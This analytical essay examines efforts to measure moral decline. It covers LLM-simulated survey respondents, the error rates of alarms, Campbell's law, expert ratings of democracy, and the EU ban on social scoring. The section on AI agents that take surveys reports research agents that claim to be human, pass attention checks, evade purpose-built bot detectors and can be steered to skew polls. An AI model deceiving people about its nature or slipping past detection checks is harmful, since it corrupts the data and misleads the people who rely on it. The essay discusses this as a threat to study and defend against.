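Six models predicted the distribution of answers for both years. Saha and colleagues scored them by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In 80% to 87% of pairs where opinion had really shifted, both predictions were closer to one year's actual answers than to the other's. Where opinion had barely moved, the models still predicted a noticeable change about a third of the time. For large shifts in views on democracy and social inequality,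 they predicted the right direction only about half the time, no better than chance. For family and priorities in life, they predicted the right direction in 82% to 94% of cases.

Simulated individuals can be unstable as well. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated respondents built with existing methods on one model switched sides on 15% to 18% of questions when asked twice. Real people surveyed ten days apart switched on 8%. Random switches mostly cancel out in a national average, but they would make a study of who had changed their mind unreliable.

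### Predicting a survey before anyone has the results

Researchers can rule out a model's memory of the answers by recording its predictions before the answers exist. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this with a survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025. In July 2026, before the next round of interviews, they registered its predictions for 22 new questions.

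The model ranked the questions by average answer quite well, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one. It did poorly at predicting which questions would divide people most (0.31) and which would separate conservatives from liberals (0.08). The last result is partly due to the questions, many of which concerned shops, windows and travel. Even between two random halves of the real respondents, the rankings of questions by political difference had a correlation of only 0.35.

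These were new questions, so the study doesn't test whether a model can predict change. The World Values Survey offers a better opportunity to test this. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, and Saha and colleagues note that the data are not yet out. Fieldwork for the European Values Study began in December 2025 and continued in other countries through 2026, according to its *Survey 2026*.

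For a fair test, researchers would use a stored model that has no web access and whose training data end before the fieldwork. They would deposit its predictions for questions repeated from earlier waves. The timing matters because the World Values Survey lets its national investigators see and publish results before the public release, and those results could end up in a newer model's training data.

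The predictions should also have to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the last trend continues. If acceptance of divorce was 60% in one wave and 66% in the next, the rules predict 66% and 72% for the third. If the real figure is 63%, a model that predicted 70% would beat the second rule but do worse than the first. Questions on which opinion has reversed direction would be the most informative.

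### Uses alongside real interviews

Simulation is much more promising as a supplement to interviews than as a replacement for them. Questionnaires have limited space, and Bafna and colleagues' results suggest that a simulation can help researchers choose which draft questions to test on people. A mistake at that stage does little harm because people still supply the final answers.

A model can also make a small survey more precise. Bang and colleagues calculate that 50 interviews per question, combined with Claude Fable 5.2's predictions, are as precise as 81 interviews alone. The gain is greater for subgroups such as young women or rural voters. The model's predictions for a subgroup were as informative as interviews with 27 of its members when the prompt only described the group, and with 163 when the prompt also included the real national result.

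Another reasonable use is filling gaps between survey waves, since the survey has real answers from before and after each gap. Ziaei cites work by Kim and Lee, who trained a model on the General Social Survey and predicted individuals' opinions in years when a question wasn't asked, with an AUC of 0.86. Results were weaker for questions the survey had never asked. A brief swing in opinion between two waves might not show up in either one, so the model could still miss it.

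Combining interviews with predictions can hide part of a trend, though. For example, acceptance of some practice might fall from 60% to 50% between two surveys. If researchers interview 100 people each time and give the model's prediction the same weight as 23 more interviews, a model that predicts 60% both times shrinks the measured fall from 10 points to 8.1. Researchers measuring change should therefore give the model less weight, or none.

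Even people who build these systems advise against relying on them alone. Abels and colleagues say simulated answers shouldn't substitute for public consultation or high-stakes decision-making, and *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) says they must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

### AI agents that take surveys

Simulated answers can also get into surveys meant for people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online questionnaires while keeping to an invented identity. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which survey companies use to screen out careless people and simple bots. When told to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. Westwood also showed that an operator could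 instruct such agents to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where companies check identities and devices and track members' behaviour over time. They also complain that nobody can verify the results because Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between completing one survey and remaining in a panel is sound. Westwood showed that the checks could fail but did not show how often agents get through.

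The best estimate of how often AI agents answer online surveys came in October 2026. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve detection tests on 211 people whom they watched in person, and kept the five that detected AI agents but flagged few humans. Only 2.4% of those people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

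Some of those failures were probably people who pasted text or looked up answers. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an industry of people who fill in surveys for money under false pretences and can be mistaken for bots. It makes little difference to a poll about morals whether a false answer came from software or from a fraudster.

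Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. If those averages held and the share of suspect answers in a survey grew from zero to 20%, the overall average would rise from 1.04 to 1.33, and a reader could mistake that for growing tolerance of cheating.

The five tests look for signs such as typing that is too fast or too even, knowledge that few people have, and responses to instructions that only software can read. They caught every agent that outside experts had designed without knowing the tests. One designer who knew the tests in full built an agent that evaded them every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. That cost would deter someone who wants the payment, but not a government or campaign that wants to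 change the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep varying their tests, and platforms to keep verifying that their members are human.

Westwood suggests relying less on online surveys that almost anyone can join. Interviewing a random sample of people in person would keep out nearly all agents, but it costs far more. Switching a long-running online poll to interviewers could also cause a jump in its answers like the one in the European Social Survey during the pandemic.

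## How accurate an alarm would have to be

A system that acts on a measure of moral decline has to classify a trend as decline or not. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real decline. How much its alarms should be trusted depends on the rates of these two errors and on how common real decline is.

### The probability that an alarm is right

People don't agree on what counts as moral decline. Suppose they did, and that decline began in 2% of years. Suppose also that an alarm sounded in 90% of those years and in 5% of the others.

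If moral decline began in 20 out of 1,000 years, an alarm might detect 18 of those 20 but also sound in 49 of the other 980 years. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, would then be correct.

In general,

P = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

where P is the probability that an alarm is right, π the share of years in which decline begins, S the alarm's sensitivity and F its false alarm rate (1 minus its specificity). False alarms outnumber real ones for the same reason that a text classifier's flags are often wrong when a category is rare.

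If twenty years pass without moral decline and errors are independent from year to year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An alarm still raises the probability of decline from 2% to 27%, and a year without an alarm lowers it to 0.2%.

The 2% is an assumption, because nobody has a list of past declines to count. If decline began in 0.5% of years, only 8% of alarms would be right. If it began in 10% of years, 67% would be.

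### When to act on an alarm

Let C be the cost of acting when there is no decline, and B the cost of failing to act when decline is real. If the probability of decline is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and doing nothing has an expected cost of pB. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)C < pB, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

Weather forecasters use a version of this rule. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from bad weather, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds 10%. A sensible person may therefore act on warnings that usually turn out to be wrong.

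Restricting what people may say or how they may live is a different kind of precaution, because a mistake harms people who did nothing wrong. If C is nine times B, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, and an alarm that is right 27% of the time falls far short. Even an alarm that caught every real decline would be right only 29% of the time, so the false alarm rate has to fall. Setting P to 0.9 in the formula gives F = 0.002, or one false alarm in about 500 quiet years instead of one in 20.

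B should include only harm that the action would prevent. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) shows how much this matters for civil wars. Mueller and Rauh assume that an outbreak costs $100 billion and an attempt to prevent it costs $1 billion. If one attempt in four works, an attempt before a real outbreak saves $25 billion on average, so trying is worth the cost once the risk exceeds about 4%. If only one in twenty works, the risk has to exceed 20%. With their own forecasts, the best thresholds were 4.7% and about 20%. Nobody knows how often any policy against moral decline works, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for acting on an alarm about it.

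Repeated false alarms also make people ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the weather forecasters' rule and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can be higher than one based on costs and losses alone.

### Confirming a low false alarm rate

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for events that haven't happened yet. If the false alarm rate is F, the chance of n independent quiet years without a false alarm is (1 − F)ⁿ. As Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains, setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives

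F ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons. Without it, they might conclude that an operation is safe after performing it 30 times without a death, when the death rate could still be as high as 10%.

For F = 0.002, n is about 1,500, so the alarm's makers would need that many independent quiet years without a false alarm. An alarm whose actual false-alarm rate was exactly 0.2% would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, while one with a tenth of that rate would pass 74% of the time.

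This standard may be too strict. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions, and they recommend combining the record with everything else that is known. For a single decision, the average of the plausible false alarm rates matters more than the highest. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, about 490 years without a false alarm would bring the average down to 0.2%. Under another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, it would take about 240 years. Good evidence that similar alarms rarely fail could reduce the number further, but the available evidence, including Google Flu Trends and classifiers that change between versions, suggests that failures are not rare.

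Observing fifty countries for 30 years would give 1,500 country-years, but they wouldn't be independent. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), Francis Galton pointed out in 1889 that societies share histories and borrow from one another, so they can't be counted as separate cases. A monitoring system that uses the same classifier everywhere adds another connection, because a faulty update will affect every country in the same month. Neighbouring years are also connected, because most of the same people are still posting on the same platforms and a fault can last for years.

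If false alarms had a correlation of 0.2 between any two countries in the same year, and 0.5 between one year and the next in the same country, the 1,500 country-years would provide only about as much information as 50 independent ones. A perfect record would then rule out only false alarm rates above about 6%. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) gives an example of what happens when researchers ignore such correlations. A test for links between sets of geographical data should have given false positives 5% of the time, but it gave them 25% to 40% of the time when nearby places strongly resembled each other.

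Sensitivity is just as hard to check. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 percentage points requires about 35 real declines. If one happens every fifty years, that means more than 1,700 years of records.

### When a weaker alarm is enough

The highest acceptable false alarm rate is

F = S × π/(1 − π) × B/C

so a weaker alarm is enough when decline is more common or a mistake is cheaper. With a sensitivity of 90%, the limits are:

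| Decline begins in | C is a ninth of B (threshold 10%) | C equals B (threshold 50%) | C is nine times B (threshold 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of years | 17% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% of years | 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% of years | No alarm needed | 39% | 4.3% |

Where the table gives 90%, the alarm would sound as often in quiet years as in bad ones, so it would add no information. In those cases, the 10% chance of decline already equals the threshold. Where no alarm is needed, the chance of decline is already above the threshold.

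Other information can also raise the estimated chance of decline. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* points out that analysts of international conflict usually ask how often a crisis gets worse once troops are moving, rather than whether a random pair of countries will go to war. Similarly, if real decline began in 20% of the years that follow a collapse of government, 82% of the original alarm's warnings in those years would be correct. Researchers would have to estimate the 20% from past collapses, and identify the collapse without using the index.

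If B is large enough, even a weak alarm justifies a ban, and someone who regards moral decline as a catastrophe can object that B is that large. But people with opposite moral standards could use the same argument to justify opposite bans, and the alarm provides no way to tell whose estimate of B is correct.

### Matching the action to the alarm

EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, recommends that organisations building early warning systems define the possible actions before choosing the instrument. Flood warnings, for example, can lead to the early release of humanitarian funds. For moral decline, the actions might range from publishing a figure to an automatic restriction. The costs below are illustrative. The other figures again assume that decline begins in 2% of years and that the alarm catches 90% of these cases.

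| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Assumed C | Probability needed | Highest false alarm rate | Independent quiet years to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the figure and its margin of error | Readers may misinterpret it | Very small | None | No limit | None |
| Commission a study | Wasted money | B/19 | 5% | 35% | Fewer than 10 |
| Fund a voluntary programme | Wasted money, some stigma | B/3 | 25% | 5.5% | About 50 |
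| Pass a temporary restriction after a public debate | Lost liberty until it expires | 3B | 75% | 0.6% | About 500 |
| Restrict automatically | Lost liberty before anyone has checked | 9B | 90% | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

The alarm in the worked example would easily justify a study but would barely justify a voluntary programme. Much of the difference in how accurate an alarm must be for each action comes from how easily the action can be reversed. A legislature can let a temporary restriction lapse, but a person who has lost a job or custody of a child because of a false alarm may never recover what they lost.

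Publishing a figure doesn't require an alarm, but it does require an honest margin of error and a description of what the figure measures. Publication can also do harm. In The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), Corrado Scognamillo of the United Nations Development Programme warns that predictions of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. The International Organisation for Migration left some geographical detail out of its published forecast of displacement in Somalia.

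Commissioning a study is a good use of a weak alarm because the study can correct it. If the study had the same error rates as the alarm but made its mistakes independently, a positive result would raise the probability of decline from 27% to 87%, and a negative result would lower it to 4%. Hand-labelling a new sample of texts or repeating the lost-wallet experiment would come closer to independence than running another classifier on the same posts.

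### Combining indicators and repeating checks

Combining several indicators might make 90% of alarms correct, even if no single indicator is accurate enough to do so. If three indicators each have the original error rates and fail independently, all three will give a false alarm in only 0.0125% of years without a decline. An alarm that required all three would catch 73% of real declines, and 99% of its alarms would be correct.

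The benefit of combining indicators depends almost entirely on their false alarms being independent. Suppose that in 1% of quiet years a single event, such as a bitter election or a change to a major platform, sets off all three indicators. Each still has a false alarm rate of 5%, but their joint rate is now about 1%, and the combined alarm is right only 60% of the time. Adding more indicators can't bring the joint rate below 1%, which is five times the limit for an automatic restriction. Such shared errors are common, including among the sixteen language models that predicted survey results.

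Conflict researchers have had some success combining indicators. *Predicting Conflict* describes a method that sets a threshold for each of several indicators and predicts conflict when enough of them cross their thresholds. This method performed best overall among those compared, but the researchers chose the thresholds and the required number of breaches by checking them against past conflicts. Even with such checks, adding more indicators doesn't always help. Mueller and Rauh added political institutions, child mortality and the prices of 60 commodities to a model based on past violence and news reports, and got no consistent improvement. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about widely available background indicators.

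If morals change slowly, a government could also wait to see whether the alarm sounds again, but repeated alarms would add little evidence if a lasting fault triggered them every year. Three alarms in three years would be as convincing as three independent indicators only if the alarm's errors were independent from year to year. If a false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring the next year, three in a row happen in 3.2% of periods without a decline. Even if the alarm sounded all three years in 81% of real declines, three alarms in a row would be right only about 34% of the time, compared with 27% for one.

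Slow change is a reason not to act automatically. If a decline does its damage evenly over twenty years, waiting one year to investigate loses only a twentieth of B. If a restriction's C is nine times the full B, the threshold for acting immediately rises from 90% to 99.4%. The extra year is useful if researchers use it to collect a different kind of evidence.

### What conflict forecasters can achieve

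Conflict forecasters face the same problem of rare events, but they can score their forecasts against recorded outcomes. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts deaths in political violence around the world and releases new figures within about a month. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024) in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* define "any violence" as at least one battle-related death, and "armed conflict" as 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. People may dispute those definitions, but anyone can apply them to the recorded deaths.

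Forecasters can also publish predictions before the events happen. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) ran a competition in which teams predicted deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, and scored the entries month by month. As of February 2025, the organisers' benchmark model was ahead of all the entries. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes another system, which publishes new forecasts every week along with the accuracy of its earlier ones.

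Models can forecast deaths well in wars already under way. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, tested a model on deaths in 191 countries between August 2024 and July 2025. It explained 95.5% of the variance one month ahead and 89.7% twelve months ahead. Much of that variance comes from a few countries, with more than 57,000 deaths in Ukraine alone, so these scores are little evidence of whether the model can predict a new war. It explained an average of 57.6% of the variance for areas of about 50 by 50 kilometres in Africa and part of the Middle East.

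New outbreaks are much harder to predict. In Mueller and Rauh's data, violence breaks out after 3% of peaceful months, but after only about 0.2% once a country has had ten years of peace. Their model had an AUC of 0.92 overall and 0.79 for those countries. At the 4.7% threshold, it would have prompted about 25 interventions a month, and violence followed in 16% of the flagged cases. Under their assumptions about costs, acting on the alarms would still have been worthwhile, even though most were false.

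Other models have the same weakness. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.27 over 36 months. For *Predicting Local Violence* (2014), Blair, Blattman and Hartman forecast violence in 242 Liberian communities before collecting the outcomes. Their model predicted up to 88% of the violence, but many false alarms kept its overall accuracy at only 33% to 50%. Newer methods may reduce overprediction. In one example from *The geometry of conflict* (2026), on the Kenya–Somalia border, an established system predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 small areas, and a newer model predicted that many in 8. Deaths actually exceeded seven in 7 areas. Scognamillo told The Economist in May 2026 that his team had found three public models useful once strife had begun, but that all models seemed unreliable at predicting new conflicts.

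These forecasts mostly inform people who then decide what to do. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, prepared for the UK's Foreign Office, combines forecasts with simulated interventions, and its stated purpose is to provide a benchmark for internal debates.

Recorded outcomes also let forecasters learn from individual mistakes. Mueller and Rauh's model missed the violence in Belarus in August 2020. It gave a warning for Lesotho in 2014, where a political crisis led to gunfire and an alleged coup attempt but no recorded deaths, so the warning counted as false. Mueller and Rauh had 2,112 outbreaks to learn from. If a moral decline happened once every fifty years, a moral index with a 75-year record would cover one or two, and its makers would still have to persuade others that those were declines.

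## What happens when an indicator triggers action

An alarm's error rates describe how it performed while nobody had a reason to influence it. Once a moral index can trigger funding or restrictions, some people will want it to rise and others will want it to fall, so the alarm's past error rates may be a poor guide to how it will perform.

### Campbell's law

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it, and the more the statistic tends to damage the activity it is meant to track.

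Campbell gave examples, though he admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some American cities judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise that share by not recording complaints they were unlikely to solve. The share also rose when burglars caught in the act confessed to other unsolved burglaries in return for lighter sentences, and they probably sometimes confessed to ones they hadn't committed. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

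The measurement model for a survey answer needs one more term to allow for this:

x = τ + λη + γs + ε

The variable s is how much depends on the result, and γ is how much those stakes change the answer. A validation study done when nothing depends on the result has s = 0, so it can't estimate γ. A measure that is valid for describing a population may therefore still fail when its results are used to trigger action.

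The easiest way for people to respond to a moral index based on social media is to change their wording. In the earlier example, the classifier for contemptuous posts flags 11.5% of all posts, 7% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. Suppose the government announces that it will restrict anonymous accounts if the figure stays high. Users start to write half of their contemptuous posts in code words that the classifier misses. It now flags 8% of posts, a fall of 30%, although people express as much contempt as before.

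Organised groups could also push the index up. If a monitor reads a million posts a month, 10% of them contemptuous, and the trigger is 12%, a group could reach it by adding about 22,700 contemptuous posts. Eight automated accounts could do this by each posting 100 times a day. To move a random-sample survey by the same two points, the group would have to change the answers of 2% of the population, because it can't choose whom the interviewers contact. But Campbell expected that once opinion surveys affected local services, political organisations would campaign for particular answers much as they campaign for votes.

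### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome even if nobody tries to manipulate it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would alter economic activity and so invalidate itself. For example, drivers who hear that a traffic jam is forecast may take another road.

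Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change people's behaviour, the behaviour produces new data, and developers retrain the model on those data. The usual measure of error, called performative risk, takes the reaction into account:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z, θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

where θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ is its error on a case, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people have reacted to the model. Ordinary machine learning treats that distribution as fixed.

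*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of borrowers who change their finances to game a credit model. This resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but the survey describes performative prediction as a broader idea. Someone who reads that cheating is spreading may start to cheat to avoid losing out. Similarly, news coverage may have led healthy people to make the searches that inflated Google Flu Trends' estimates.

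Later scholars answered Morgenstern by showing that an accurate forecast can exist as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose the share of contemptuous posts next year will be

y = 30 − 0.5f

where f is the published forecast, because a worse forecast makes people more careful. A forecast of 30% leads to an actual figure of 15%, but a forecast of 20% comes true.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, no matter how their predictions affect the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. In an invented example, 10% of taxpayers cheat if they read a forecast that 10% will, and 40% cheat if they read a forecast that 40% will. Both forecasts are accurate, but publishing the second would do great harm.

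Acting on an alarm makes its record harder to interpret, because preventing a decline makes a correct warning look false. The earlier alarm was right 18 times out of 67. If the government's response prevents half of those 18 declines, only 9 warnings will appear correct, and the alarm's apparent accuracy will fall from 27% to 13%.

A useless policy can also look successful. Suppose an index of moral decline has a true average of 50 and fluctuates randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 3. If the trigger is 56, readings that set it off will average about 57, and the readings a year later will average 50. Officials would see an average improvement of about 7 points even if their policy had no effect.

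### How Doing Business ended

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a business there. In June 2020, Bank staff reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. Management paused the next edition and ordered reviews, and on 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced that it would end the report.

The outside law firm WilmerHale found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) reports that insiders under pressure from national governments pushed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did.

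The altered figures looked ordinary. The 2018 edition of the Doing Business report ranked China 78th with a score of 65.3, similar to the year before, according to Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021). A program that searched for sudden jumps would probably have failed to detect the alteration.

Critics also blamed the ranking for changing government policy. Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) argues that the ranking started a race to the bottom in which governments dismantled labour rights and environmental safeguards to attract investors. This would be an example of the second part of Campbell's law, but the claim comes from a group that had campaigned against the report for years, and it needs evidence beyond the findings about altered data.

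A national moral index would be at least as exposed to pressure. A ministry that had promised moral renewal would want the figures to improve, while one that wanted new powers would want them to get worse. Automation wouldn't remove the temptation, since people would still choose the model, the prompt and the weights, and small changes to these can reverse a trend. An automatic trigger would also have acted on the altered data in the 2018 edition before management learned of the problems in 2020.

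### Is the world becoming less democratic?

Doing Business went wrong because people altered its data. The dispute over democratic decline raises a harder problem, because honest experts might all become stricter in their ratings at the same time.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) and Freedom House rely on experts to rate countries, and their average scores fell modestly in the decade to 2021. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, compared these scores with mostly countable indicators and found little sign of a global decline. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and attempts to evade term limits showed no clear trend. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to stay in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer murdered.

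Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the counts miss. Or experts who read constant news about threats to democracy may judge the same conduct more harshly than before. In that case,

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

V-Dem usually has five to ten experts for each rating, and its statistical model adjusts for how harsh or lenient each expert is. But it assumes their standards stay constant over time. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least some of the gap. If leaders had become better at subtle manipulation, they should be winning more elections, and they aren't.

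In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues reply on behalf of V-Dem that counting also involves hidden judgements. They add that elected leaders now tend to concentrate power by weakening courts, the press and civil society, and election results may not reveal this. Their index shows clear declines in 32 countries and clear gains in 11 between 2012 and 2022. Experts rate specific matters such as election violence, not democracy in general, and the team found no evidence in its tests that these experts had grown more pessimistic. They concede that their model probably couldn't correct the ratings if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time.

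Little and Meng suggested that worries about American politics might have coloured the ratings. Gorokhovskaia (2024) answers in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that most of Freedom House's analysts are based outside the United States. This weakens the suggestion, though those analysts may read much of the same news.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by using countable indicators to estimate the scores that experts would give. They read the result as evidence of backsliding. Little and Meng point out in a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that the trend is almost identical to the one they had found themselves and the changes are well within the margins of error. They also say that nobody has yet directly tested for the kind of shared bias they propose. They add that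 the two sets of measures differ only modestly, and that none of their critics disputes that electoral competition has held steady.

A moral index built on expert ratings has the same weakness, as does one built on a classifier that its developers keep retraining on new human labels. The risk is probably greater for morals, since people have reported moral decline for as long as pollsters have asked. Counting acts such as returned wallets would avoid much of the problem but miss subtler changes, such as those in how people treat their employees or elderly parents.

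If a government had tied an automatic response to the state of world democracy, whether it went ahead could have depended on which indicator the government chose. Requiring a decline both in indicators based on human judgement and in those that aren't would guard against shifting standards, but the system would miss any decline that only human judgement can detect.

### Should governments monitor morals?

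Even an accurate index wouldn't give anyone the authority to act on it. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 69% of Americans said government policies significantly affect people's moral values, about 10 points more than in 1996 or 2006. Yet respondents opposed federal involvement in promoting those values by 50% to 45%. That gap could be sampling noise, but support has clearly fallen since 1996, when 60% favoured involvement.

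Democrats account for much of the change. Their support fell from 58% in 1996 to 43% in 2006 and 29% in 2026, while about six in ten Republicans were in favour each time. Gallup asked about promoting values, not monitoring them. A parent might welcome lessons about honesty at school and still object to software that reads the family's posts.

The argument for public monitoring is that people already make claims about moral decline, often with poor data. A statistics office could repeat questions about specific acts, publish its errors and show when a popular fear was unfounded. It might also detect a real fall in honesty early, while mild remedies could still work, and none of this requires the government to punish anyone.

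Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill object that the state may restrict adults only to prevent harm to others, and that it should not enforce one contested idea of a good life. Supporters of moral legislation reply that no state is neutral, since schools teach honesty and laws against fraud enforce it.

That reply is partly right, but it does little to justify a moral index. If fraud or assault is rising, a government can measure the offence and act on it directly. The items that don't harm other people include birth control, gambling and babies outside marriage, and citizens disagree about which direction is decline. The best case for an index is a diffuse harm such as falling trust between strangers, which crime figures may miss. Even then, the index is a better reason to investigate than to compel people to change their behaviour.

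Monitoring speech can also do harm before any restriction begins. People who know that the state is scoring their language may avoid controversial subjects altogether, which narrows public debate and makes the data less informative.

### Would the EU's social scoring ban apply?

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of social scoring. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* reproduce its text and explain the conditions, all of which must hold for the prohibition to apply. The AI system must score or sort people, individually or in groups, using data that cover some length of time. The score must draw either on how they behave socially or on their personal characteristics, including ones that the system only infers or predicts.

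For the ban to apply, the score must then lead to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" of certain people or groups. That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Recital 31, an explanatory passage quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refers to "whole groups thereof", so the ban can also cover systems that score groups instead of individuals.

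In principle, the Commission excludes a legal entity's score from the ban if the score isn't based on individuals' behaviour or characteristics, even if it affects people indirectly. The Commission's example is a score that influences a municipality's budget. But the ban may apply if an organisation's score aggregates its members' behaviour and directly affects them, as with a score for all the students at a particular school.

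These rules suggest different answers for different uses of a moral index:

| Use of an AI-based index | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a national figure | Almost certainly not | Nobody receives worse treatment |
| Cut the budget of a low-scoring town | Unclear | The score rests on residents' behaviour, but the effect on them may be indirect |
| Impose a curfew on low-scoring districts | Probably | A group's score directly harms its members |
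| Restrict everyone in the country | Unclear | The Commission defines unfavourable treatment by comparison with other people |
| Withdraw benefits from people with "immoral" posts | Very probably | Behaviour online affects treatment in an unrelated context |

A curfew in one district fits the law's wording better than a restriction on the whole country, even though the national restriction would affect more people. A government might also argue that its software classifies posts rather than people. But the law covers inferred characteristics of groups, and the Commission requires courts and regulators to look at each case.

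The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the European Commission's guidelines aren't binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports no enforcement action under the ban, so these borderline cases remain untested.

### Human decision and other safeguards

No published proposal appears to give an AI system authority to act alone on its own assessment of a society's morals. The Commission describes a government system that rates citizens across many areas of life and restricts those with low scores, but this is an example of what the law forbids, and it scores individuals rather than a population. Action is more likely to become automatic through officials who formally decide but approve whatever the system recommends.

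Under the Commission's guidelines, a human assessment doesn't take a system outside the ban if the AI score still plays a sufficiently important part in the decision. Reviewers therefore need their own evidence, enough time and the power to refuse. If 27% of alarms are right, and reviewers reject 60% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones, then 47% of the remaining alarms will be right. That is a useful gain, but still far below the 90% threshold in the earlier example of an automatic restriction.

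Whoever builds the index should publish its standard of decline, weights, prompts, model version and threshold before collecting the data. This lets critics find mistakes, but it also helps people who want to manipulate the result. Keeping the threshold secret would be a poor solution, because citizens couldn't check whether the government had followed its own rule. It is better to publish the rules but keep the sample unpredictable, by drawing texts or respondents at random and releasing the details afterwards. An independent agency should run the index, and outsiders should audit it. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that contractors were teaching the test.

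A population index is harder to appeal than a personal score. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people can demand meaningful information about how an automated decision used their data, including the procedures and principles behind a score. According to FPF, the Dutch Council of State held that a man whom the tax authority had put on a fraud-warning list could challenge in court a later letter refusing him compensation. But someone under a district-wide curfew may have no personal score to contest. The law would have to let residents challenge the index itself, including its data and error rates. It would also have to suspend the measure while a court considers a serious challenge.

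Any restriction should also expire on a fixed date. Without one, officials could justify keeping the restriction if the index improved, by saying it was working, or if the index got worse, by saying the country needed it more than ever. Renewal should require a new vote and evidence from outside the index, because the restriction may have changed what people say.

Governments can get some evidence of whether a response works by starting with reversible steps, such as a voluntary programme, in a random half of the districts the indicator flags. Readings that were high by chance will fall back in both halves, so the difference between the halves measures the programme's effect better than the change in the programme districts alone. Researchers would need to compare conduct as well as language, because people in the programme might learn which words the classifier counts.
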